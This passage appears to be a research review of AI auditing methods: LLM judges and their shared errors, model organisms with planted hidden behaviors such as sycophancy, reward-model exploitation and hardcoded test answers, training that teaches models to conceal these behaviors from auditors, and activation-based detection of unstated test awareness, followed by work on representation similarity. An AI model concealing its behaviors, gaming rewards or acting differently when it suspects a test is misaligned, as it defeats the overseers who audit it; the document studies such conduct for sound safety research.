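In three of the four studies with small effects, judges assessed fairly specific conduct, such as whether an agent acted when it should have stopped. Those judgments may depend less on a judge's preferences than ranking eight medical answers does. But GPT-5's errors about its own code show that a precise question alone doesn't remove the bias. A simple precaution is to ignore a judge's verdicts on its own outputs, as the study of misaligned agents did.

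### Judges from another family

Auditors often go further and choose a judge from a different company. How much this helps depends on both the judge's accuracy and the overlap in its errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define *false agreement* as the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

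false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the target and the judge each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving the judge's error rate to 10% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, an auditor gains more from a judge that makes fewer mistakes than from one whose mistakes are somewhat less correlated with the target's.

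Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on simple true and false statements. They read each model's verdict from its activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

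The results also bear on whether to use a judge or a reader. When both methods were set to accept the same number of statements, false agreement fell from 13.3% of false claims with the models' written answers to 9.1% with probes. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Probing an observer can therefore recover knowledge that it fails to express, but doesn't make its errors more independent.

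An auditor can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking about both a statement and its opposite. A model that agrees that 61 is less than 72, and also agrees that it is greater, must be wrong once. If the judge and the target both do this, they share an error. With a correction for a general tendency to say yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It can't reveal a consistent mistake, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

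Other recent work also gives little reason to rely on switching providers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of model built for grading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

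Judges don't consistently prefer models that work the way they do. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which generate text by a different process. Two of its six judges were harsher on answers from their own type of model, although five of the six favored their own outputs. A judge's model family is therefore probably a weak guide to what it will miss.

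### From quiz errors to behavior

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer. It applies directly to behaviors that involve false claims, such as inventing citations, giving dangerous medical advice or writing code with a security hole. If a judge makes the same error about a drug as the target, it can interpret the target's advice correctly and still fail to flag it as dangerous.

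The same overlap is much less clearly a problem for detecting flattery, evasiveness or manipulation. A judge can detect these from the wording without knowing any disputed fact. A model that flatters its users might still recognize a flattering reply when an auditor asks about it. Two models that miss the same chemistry questions may therefore differ completely in which behaviors they detect.

Behavioral blind spots could still plausibly arise. If the judge and the target both learned to end every answer with an offer of help, the judge may treat this as normal and leave it out when an auditor asks for anything unusual. This would be a mistake about what is worth reporting, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure. Comparing the target's answers with those of a model without the habit would make the habit easier to notice.

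A clearer prompt may not correct such a judge. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges with new context and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but generally didn't change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with their existing standards. If an auditor defines a behavior differently from the way the judge learned it, the verdicts may still be based on the judge's definition.

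Studies of open-ended judgments offer some indirect evidence of shared errors. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the person's ratings correlated at about 0.65. But if the person's rating was unusual, all the models would deviate from it in the same direction, so the correlation also reflects human error.

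Agreement between judges is just as hard to interpret. In *Audit tools of the trade*, three judges from different Chinese companies scored harmful compliance, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and sycophancy. Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They may have mostly recognized the same real behavior, or they may also have overlooked the same cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to score every transcript, which limits the influence of any one lenient judge but doesn't correct for cases that all three miss.

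If similarity on quizzes predicts behavioral blind spots, the judges most similar to the target should miss a behavior more often than equally accurate but less similar judges. A direct test would need transcripts that researchers know contain the behavior, and judges whose similarity to the target they have already measured.

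## Testing observers on planted behaviors

Researchers can obtain such transcripts by training the behavior into a model themselves. In an ordinary audit, the auditor can check every finding in the report but can't count the findings that are missing. Let R be the set of differences that an observer reports and T, as before, the set of true differences. Two fractions then describe how well the observer did:

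precision = |R ∩ T| / |R|

recall = |R ∩ T| / |T|

The auditor estimates precision by testing each finding on new answers. Estimating recall requires knowing the size of T, the set of all differences between the two language models, and nobody can list every difference.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods in which language models propose behaviors. The false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are wrong, was between 0.4 and 0.95. A statistical filter lowered it to about 0.1, but with the same number of queries the filtered methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. The researchers could count the true discoveries but not calculate what share of all true behaviors they represented, because "true effects usually cannot be enumerated".

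A planted behavior gives T one known member. If researchers plant K behaviors, one per model, and an observer reports k of them, its recall on planted behaviors is k/K. This figure does not count anything else the models do differently.

### How researchers plant a behavior

Researchers usually plant a behavior by fine-tuning a model, and they call the result a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had the behavior. After this second kind of training, Llama behaved as the documents described when a system prompt identified it as PRISM-4.

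Models trained on documents often described their hidden behavior when asked, which would make an audit too easy. The researchers therefore trained all the models to stop. A lighter version of this training used answers with the admissions removed, and a stricter version also penalized the original answers.

Researchers have to check that the planted behavior occurs, and that it occurs only when it should. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They measured how often the model chose the biased answer when a question said the patient was Asian, and how often it did when the same question didn't. They also found that fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that distort an audit. One earlier set of models had learned to answer only yes or no, and could no longer explain a decision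 to an auditor who asked.

Such side effects are real differences too. An error in AuditBench's training data taught some models to write the user's next message after their own answer. The worst-affected model did this in about 66% of test answers before the researchers corrected the data and retrained it. An observer that reported the fake messages would have been right, but its report would have counted as a failure under a score based only on the planted behavior.

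An easier way to plant a behavior is to put it in the model's instructions. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one of 36 personas and compared its answers with those of the same model without the persona. Each persona had its own group of prompts. For each group, a language model saw about 20 pairs of answers and proposed a difference between the two versions. A second language model then had to use that difference to tell which version had written new answers.

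This method recovered the persona in every run. However, a run counted as a success if any of the 35 groups about other personas produced a validated proposal that matched, and on average 65% of the groups did. A much weaker observer could also have scored 100%, so the test shows that the method works but would not show which of two observers is better.

### A judge and a reader on the same answers

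In February 2026, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reported a harder test that applied a judge-based method and a reader-based method to the same outputs. Each pair of models answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The judge-based method was much like Jiang and colleagues' clustering baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote notes on each pair of answers and a hypothesis for each group of similar notes. The researchers discarded any group in which fewer than 65% of the notes pointed to the same model.

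The reader-based method was Jiang and colleagues' pipeline with Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. The researchers gave the reader the prompts. They also raised the number of hypotheses from 10 to 40 to match the judge-based method's output.

They then tested every hypothesis on answers to 500 new prompts. For each pair, Gemini judged which answer showed the property more, without being told which model the hypothesis named. The *frequency* of a hypothesis, f in the earlier formula, is the share of pairs in which Gemini picked one of the answers. Its *accuracy*, a, is the share of those pairs in which Gemini picked the answer from the model the hypothesis named.

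The first planted behavior was risky financial advice, in a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. These were some of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned model:

| Hypothesis | Method | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Judge | 3.4% | 100% |
| Gives much shorter answers | Judge | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Makes up facts | Judge | 39.1% | 71.3% |
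| Gives potentially harmful advice as a simple, confident solution | Reader | 17.2% | 96.5% |
| Promotes aggressive growth strategies and uses more pronouns | Reader | 3.4% | 82.4% |

Both methods found the planted harm. The reader's broader wording applied to five times as many pairs as the judge's but was slightly less accurate.

Only the judge-based method reported that the average answer had shrunk from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The reader-based method pools over tokens, which discards length, but in the next test it still reported shorter answers, in a hypothesis that also mentioned the marker at the end of a text. A latent that responds to endings can evidently make up for some of the lost information.

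That test used a version of Gemma 2 9B with a planted assumption that the user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption, but both reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The planting had worked, since the model showed the assumption when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But a Claude model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out. Among 200 new answers sampled from each model for these 57 prompts, fewer than 7% showed the assumption, with no significant difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. A further test with 513 more suitable prompts gave the same result.

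The planted difference was therefore almost absent from the text, so this failure is not evidence against either observer. But better prompts might not have been enough. Gemini classified one answer about packing for Morocco as assuming a female user and another as neutral, although both advised modest clothing, "especially for women".

The third comparison, between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had no planted behavior. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables. The judge-based hypothesis was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the reader-based one described the pipe and hyphen characters that produce a table. Three language models rated how abstract each hypothesis was from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.0 for the judge-based method and 1.33 for the reader-based one. Only the reader-based method directly reported an increase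 in mathematical notation, which the researchers confirmed by counting equations (up from 5.2% of answers to 11.1%).

Attention to small details helps find formatting changes, but it can obscure harmful changes. One reader-based hypothesis about the risky Qwen model was that it used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. A busy auditor could stop reading after the part about connecting words and miss that the model was encouraging harm.

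The study holds the target's outputs and the final check fixed, which makes it the fairest published comparison of the two approaches. It can't show what the choice of observer model contributes, because the methods differ in several other ways. Gemini compared two answers side by side, while Llama processed them separately. The Gemini method then grouped written notes, while the Llama method counted latents. Gemini also labeled and summarized the latents, so a concept that it handles badly could be missing from both reports. And because Gemini checked the hypotheses, it may have accepted those from its own notes more readily. To limit this, the researchers had Gemini rephrase the latent-based hypotheses in the same format.

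Frequency and accuracy also apply only to hypotheses that reached a report. The researchers knew that the reader-based method had missed the change in length because the other method had found it. If both had missed it, neither score would have reflected the miss. Each method found one of the two planted behaviors, but two behaviors are far too few to estimate recall.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

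AuditBench covers a much wider set of 14 behaviors, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests and becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. Two ways of planting each behavior and two ways of training the model not to admit it give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The observer is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The agent succeeds if a language model decides that at least one guess is right. Each combination of target and tools had 16 runs. Unlike the observers in the previous comparison, this agent chooses its own prompts, so it can fail by asking the wrong questions or misunderstanding the answers.

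Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent one extra tool at a time. With *text completion*, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. With *user sampling*, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. With *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. In the "batch" versions, another model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
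|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The target's training affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the lighter concealment training. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An observer's recall on models trained one way is therefore a poor predictor of its recall on models trained another way.

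The scoring is also generous, because nine wrong guesses out of ten don't lower the score. An auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to investigate all ten. Madras and colleagues adapted one of their methods from this study, and that method was among those with high false discovery rates.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. One tool used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, as Jiang's team did, but applied it to the target's own activations. In a model that hardcoded test answers to cheat on programming tasks, latents for competitive programming formats became active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent made this kind of error with plain text too. The Petri summaries directly described the model that became increasingly peppy, but the agent mistook its enthusiasm for sycophancy.

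Latents helped with one behavior, skepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model with this behavior, they raised the auditing agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with either batch prefilling or batch text completion, so it didn't need the latents.

AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator throughout, so it compares tools rather than observers. Wang and colleagues compared several open models with GPT-5 on a small sample of their models with planted behaviors, but only to choose an affordable auditor. They then used Gemma 4 31B for the full study. Across 163 models with medical biases, Gemma's success without access to activations correlated at 0.79 with how often the target mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Gemma usually struggled when the target's text contained little trace of the bias.

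### What the target's activations add

Access to more than the text can help in such cases. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and the original model give to every possible next token, even in texts unrelated to the planted behavior. On models with hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. *Simple LLM Baselines* used a similar test to find the tokens on which two Gemini versions diverged most, and found mainly differences in formatting.

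Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, worked with the activations themselves. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two copies of the target. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The *reconstructor* receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimizes the average squared error

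E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The text has to carry information about the activation for this error to fall. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which has a fixed list of latents, the verbalizer can write anything. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude.

They used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without writing that it was one. For each transcript, they took activations at 50 random tokens and looked for signs of this representation in the explanations. More than 5% of transcripts showed such signs on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. An observer that read only the text would have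 missed all the unwritten cases.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly in its text. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a check of the written text did. The suspicion appeared in a small part of a long answer, and the 50 tokens often fell outside that part.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a planted objective, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It was trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these and to hide the reason. An auditing agent had to find as many of these habits as it could, as well as their root cause. The root cause was that Haiku knew it was exploiting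 documented errors in reward models.

With conversation and the verbalizer, the agent could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Adding the verbalizer did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. This is consistent with the distinction between cause and trace, since anyone who reads an omelette recipe can see that it includes chocolate, but not why. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help to find the cause, because it had latents for individual habits but none for errors in reward models.

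These results depend on choices that an auditor could easily get wrong, such as which layer to use. A verbalizer trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced text about reward models, while one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through did not. Verbalizers' explanations also contain false statements about the text being explained, although a claim that recurs in the explanations of several tokens is more likely to be true. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a long transcript is impractical. Because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, an outside auditor of a closed model can't train one.

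### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the reader model while keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed, and as of early December 2026 no published study seems to have done so with planted behaviors. The closest results are about how well judges find errors in documents or code, rather than behaviors. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test with astrophysics papers, the best of three models detected about five times as many planted errors as the worst.

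*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that, with eight readings of each program, the original auditor found 33 of 110 code errors (30%), while a stronger model from the company whose model had written the code found 4. The stronger model flagged less code of every kind, and the sampling settings changed along with the model, so the change of model may not explain the whole drop. A high-reasoning model from another company found 32.7% of the errors with only four readings, so the study doesn't show that stronger models are worse auditors.

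A test of observers could start from AuditBench's published models. The researchers would collect answers once from each model with a planted behavior and from its original, then give every observer the same texts. They would first have to confirm that the planted behavior appears in those texts. Otherwise they would repeat the Gemma result and blame the observers for missing a behavior that the texts don't show.

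Each reader also needs its own dictionary, which makes it difficult to change only the reader. The dictionaries should have the same size, type and training text, and come from comparable layers. Each reader should have several dictionaries trained with different random seeds, because two such dictionaries can share as few as 30% of their latents. With only one dictionary per reader, a difference due to the seed might look like a difference between readers. The models that label latents, write hypotheses and check them would stay the same.

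The researchers could then score recall after each stage by recording, for every planted behavior, whether any latent separates the two sets of answers, whether that latent makes the shortlist, whether a hypothesis names the behavior and whether the judge accepts it. If a behavior is lost at the first stage for only one reader, the cause is that reader or its dictionary. If it is lost for every reader when Gemini summarizes the latents, a different reader wouldn't help. Testing pairs of models without a planted difference would show how often each reader produces false findings.

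When comparing two readers, the number of behaviors matters more than the number of models. Suppose that, out of 14 behaviors, reader A finds 6 that reader B misses, B finds 2 that A misses, and they agree on the other 6. If the readers were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time. With 56 behaviors in the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8, and the probability would fall to 0.7%. AuditBench's 56 models can't provide that much evidence, because they contain only 14 different behaviors.

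AuditBench also includes versions of its models based on Qwen 3 14B. If Llama and Qwen readers each processed answers from both families, the results would show whether a reader does better on its own relatives or whether one reader is simply better overall. The strength of a behavior can vary too. Wang and colleagues mixed the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the fine-tuned one, W₁:

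W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

In one of the researchers' models, biased answers were about as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below their threshold at q = 0.6. A tester could lower q step by step to find the weakest version of a behavior that each reader still detects.

Even a large experiment of this kind would probably overestimate recall in real audits. Behaviors planted by narrow fine-tuning tend to leave clearer marks than behaviors that develop gradually over ordinary training. Researchers also have to describe a behavior before they can plant it or recognize it in a report, so the test would leave out behaviors that nobody has a concept for yet.

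## How far different models share representations and features

No published experiment seems to have changed only the reader model, so the evidence on whether the choice matters is indirect. An optimistic auditor could argue as follows:

1. As language models become more capable, they converge on the same representations.
2. A capable reader therefore has the features that matter in any other model's text.
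3. It therefore matters little which capable model the auditor chooses as the reader.

The argument requires the candidate readers to resemble one another. If readers A and B both represent flattery, either could reveal that a target flatters its users, but if only A does, B's report will probably leave the flattery out. The readers don't have to resemble the target, since a reader needs to represent only the trace of a behavior.

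### How researchers compare representations

To compare two models' representations, researchers run both on the same texts and check whether texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Comparing the activations value by value isn't useful, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions, and even if they have the same number, the seventeenth value in one has no particular connection with the seventeenth in the other.

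A standard measure is linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X be a table of the first model's activations, with one row per text and one column per dimension, and let Y be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An entry of YᵀX is far from zero if one dimension of the second model rises and falls with one dimension of the first across the texts. The denominator corrects for how much the activations vary within each model. The score is 1 if one model's activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if no dimension of one correlates with any dimension of the other.

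A high score can hide a missing feature. Suppose the first model represents eleven uncorrelated features, each along its own axis. Ten have a variance of 1 across the texts, and the eleventh has a variance of 0.1. The second model has the same first ten but lacks the eleventh. Leaving out the number of texts, which cancels, ‖XᵀX‖ is √(10 + 0.1²) = √10.01, ‖YᵀY‖ is √10, and ‖YᵀX‖² is 10, so

CKA = 10 / (√10.01 × √10) = √(10/10.01) ≈ 0.9995

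The eleventh feature accounts for 1% of the first model's variance, but CKA squares the variances, so its weight is only 0.1%. Rare features have even less influence. A feature that equals 1 in a fraction p of the texts and 0 in the rest has a variance of p(1 − p). If the eleventh feature marks a dangerous behavior that appears in one text in a thousand, its variance is about 0.001, and the second model would have a CKA score of 0.99999995 without it.

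Another measure uses *mutual nearest neighbors*. For each text, researchers list the k most similar texts according to each model, calculate the fraction that the two lists share, and average that fraction over all texts. If the two lists for a text share 6 of 10 neighbors, that text scores 0.6. Unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1) with n texts, or roughly 0.01 for 10 neighbors among 1,024 texts.

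*Model stitching* tests whether one model can use another's activations. Researchers join the first layers of one model to the last layers of another, with a simple trainable layer in between to translate. If the combined model performs well on a task, that shows only that the first model's activations contain the features the second model's layers need for that task. For example, a stitched model could classify news articles by topic perfectly even if its first layers had no representation of sarcasm.

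### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts are the shadows, and under the hypothesis networks recover more and more of the world that produced them.

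Some of the evidence came from earlier stitching experiments. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi found that they could combine layers from vision models trained on two different photo collections, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Huh and colleagues themselves compared 78 vision models and found that the models that performed well on many tasks were more alike than the weak ones.

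They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, they checked whether the image's nearest neighbors in a vision model matched the caption's nearest neighbors in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched the vision model's.

Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence between models' representations. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ways to fit the same data. They also argued mathematically that, in an idealized world, certain learning methods arrive at the same similarities between events whether they learn from images or text. The argument assumes that every observation preserves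 all the information about the event behind it.

The hypothesis has limits that matter for auditing. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models can't converge if their training data contain different information. An observer model trained in 2024 has seen no text about the events of 2026, so however capable it is, it may miss a target model's false claims about them. The argument for convergence also assumes systems trained for many tasks, whereas a specialized model might do better with its own shortcuts.

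Huh and colleagues found that the best match between a language model and a vision model scored only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or reflected major differences.

### The disputes of 2026

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued that part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Raw CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and this baseline rises with the number of dimensions. If both models' activations are noise with d independent dimensions, the expected score for n texts is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 3,200 dimensions and 800 texts. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still makes wide models look more alike.

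Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 pairs, and the highest score will be above average even if the models have nothing in common.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, and recalculated the best score many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of these shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated version of an observed score s is

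max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Calibration changes a raw score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 to 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which items are close together but not on the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

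*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the neighbor evidence. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a photo of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model might pick a different car seen from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the overlap for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable only when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbors. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

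Models that process the same kind of input, as all models that read text do, agreed much more closely. When Koepke and colleagues had pairs of language models read the same detailed captions, the models ranked the distances between captions in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The best correlation between a vision model and a language model was 0.64. In the larger collections, pairs of models with the same kind of input, such as two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA, still shared 35% to 62% of their nearest neighbors.

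These figures support the first step of the argument for readers, but only for overall structure. Two models can have a correlation of 0.95 across all distances and still disagree widely about a few unusual texts, and with a neighbor overlap of 62%, nearly four in ten neighbors differ. The texts were also picture descriptions, which contain few of the behaviors an auditor would look for.

Koepke and colleagues also found a case where CKA barely reflected a disagreement between two real models. They rebuilt the activations of a vision model and a language model from only the three directions along which each varied most. Those directions held about 30% of the variance but 80% of the weight in CKA. Adding the remaining directions lowered the correlation between the two models' distances by 0.20, because the models disagreed about the finer details, but lowered CKA by only 0.01.

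*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026 by Shi, Han and colleagues, argues that studies of how far models share representations disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. For example, stretching the larger distances in a model without changing their order lowers its CKA score but leaves every list of neighbors the same. They also found that calibration itself can remove a trend. For one family of language models, calibrating the best match over all layers changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its original direction when they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end. They consider global convergence an open question, and attribute at least part of the collapse in neighbor overlap to the fact that an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection.

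*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what fixes the content of a representation, because without one, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for genuine representation. Auditors face a practical version of this problem. If flattery and exclamation marks usually occur together, two observer models might agree on which answers are similar even though one tracks flattery and the other tracks exclamation marks. They would then disagree about a target model that flattered its users without exclamation marks.

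### Similar inputs, different outputs

Most of these studies average over a whole collection of texts. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, split their comparison by the difficulty of the text and the stage of processing. They gave 16 language models from eight families 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, just before the model began its answer. For the main results, they averaged over all 91 pairs of 14 models, and they used the two larger models as a check.

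| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
| Trained models, all 800 problems | 0.612 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on the problems they failed than on the ones they solved. One would expect the reverse if models were converging on an accurate picture of the world. The gap was about the same for the two larger models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems each model spreads its attention more evenly over the text, which makes its activations less specific to that model, but their evidence for this is only correlational.

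Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They proposed this after seeing the results and say that it needs independent testing. The gap was negligible for everyday situations (0.007), so the main pattern comes mostly from science and misconceptions.

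Similar activations didn't mean similar answers either. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they agreed. A high CKA score between two observers is therefore poor evidence that they would reach the same verdict on a text.

Usama and Chang separated the stages of processing by training a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They called the layers before the probe first beat chance "pre-decision" and the rest "post-decision". In 89 of the 91 pairs, CKA was at least 0.40 lower in the post-decision layers. They conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently. This fits the stitching results, in which early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because the same paper gives an average CKA of 0.917 for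 deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

### Why untrained models score higher

Pairs of untrained models scored higher on similarity (0.864) than pairs of trained ones (0.612), even though untrained models haven't learned to represent flattery or anything else. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' shared design, in which information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, each layer adds its output to the previous activation, and a normalization step keeps the values in a similar range. Two random networks built this way can give similar activations to texts that resemble each other on the surface. Each network then learns its own distinctions during training, which makes their activations less alike.

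Chance probably contributes as well. These models' activations have roughly 1,500 to 5,000 dimensions, more than the number of problems, and unlike Gröger and colleagues, Usama and Chang didn't subtract a baseline. But untrained models also scored higher on their neighbor measure (0.592 against 0.435), which is much less sensitive to this effect.

The 0.612 for trained models looks inconsistent with the 0.830 and 0.897 in the same table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that 0.612 covers all 800 problems, while the two higher figures come from about 200 problems each, and raw CKA tends to rise with fewer texts. The choice of layers may matter too. A simple average of the scores before and after the decision would be 0.57, so an average over the whole network could easily be near 0.6.

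The random baseline should therefore be compared only with the 0.612. It shows that a CKA of 0.86 is not by itself evidence of shared learned features. It doesn't show that trained models share no learned features, because two models can share many and still score lower than two networks that have learned none.

### Matching individual features

An audit depends on particular features. Usama and Chang tested one property, whether a model's activations can be used to predict that it will answer correctly. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time about whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The advantage is small, but this property concerns the model's own performance rather than the text it reads.

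Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare thousands of properties at once. In October 2024, two teams published the first broad tests of this kind on language models. They tested *feature universality*, the idea that different models learn the same features.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared two small models with different designs. Pythia-160M is a transformer, like most current language models, while Mamba-130M carries information forward in a running summary of the text. Both use the same tokenizer and learned from the same collection, the Pile. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents for every layer of each model and ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia latent i, they then found the Mamba latent j whose values correlated with it most closely:

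ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the lists of the latents' values on the million tokens. To see how much of any mismatch was due to the different designs, they repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model, and again with a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia:

| Pythia's latents compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
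| The same Pythia, with new dictionaries | 0.81 |

Changing the model's design lowered the average by only 0.02 beyond the effect of a new seed. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba above 0.95, and matching latents tended to be at about the same relative depth in both models. But the researchers found almost no similarity between the models' individual neurons.

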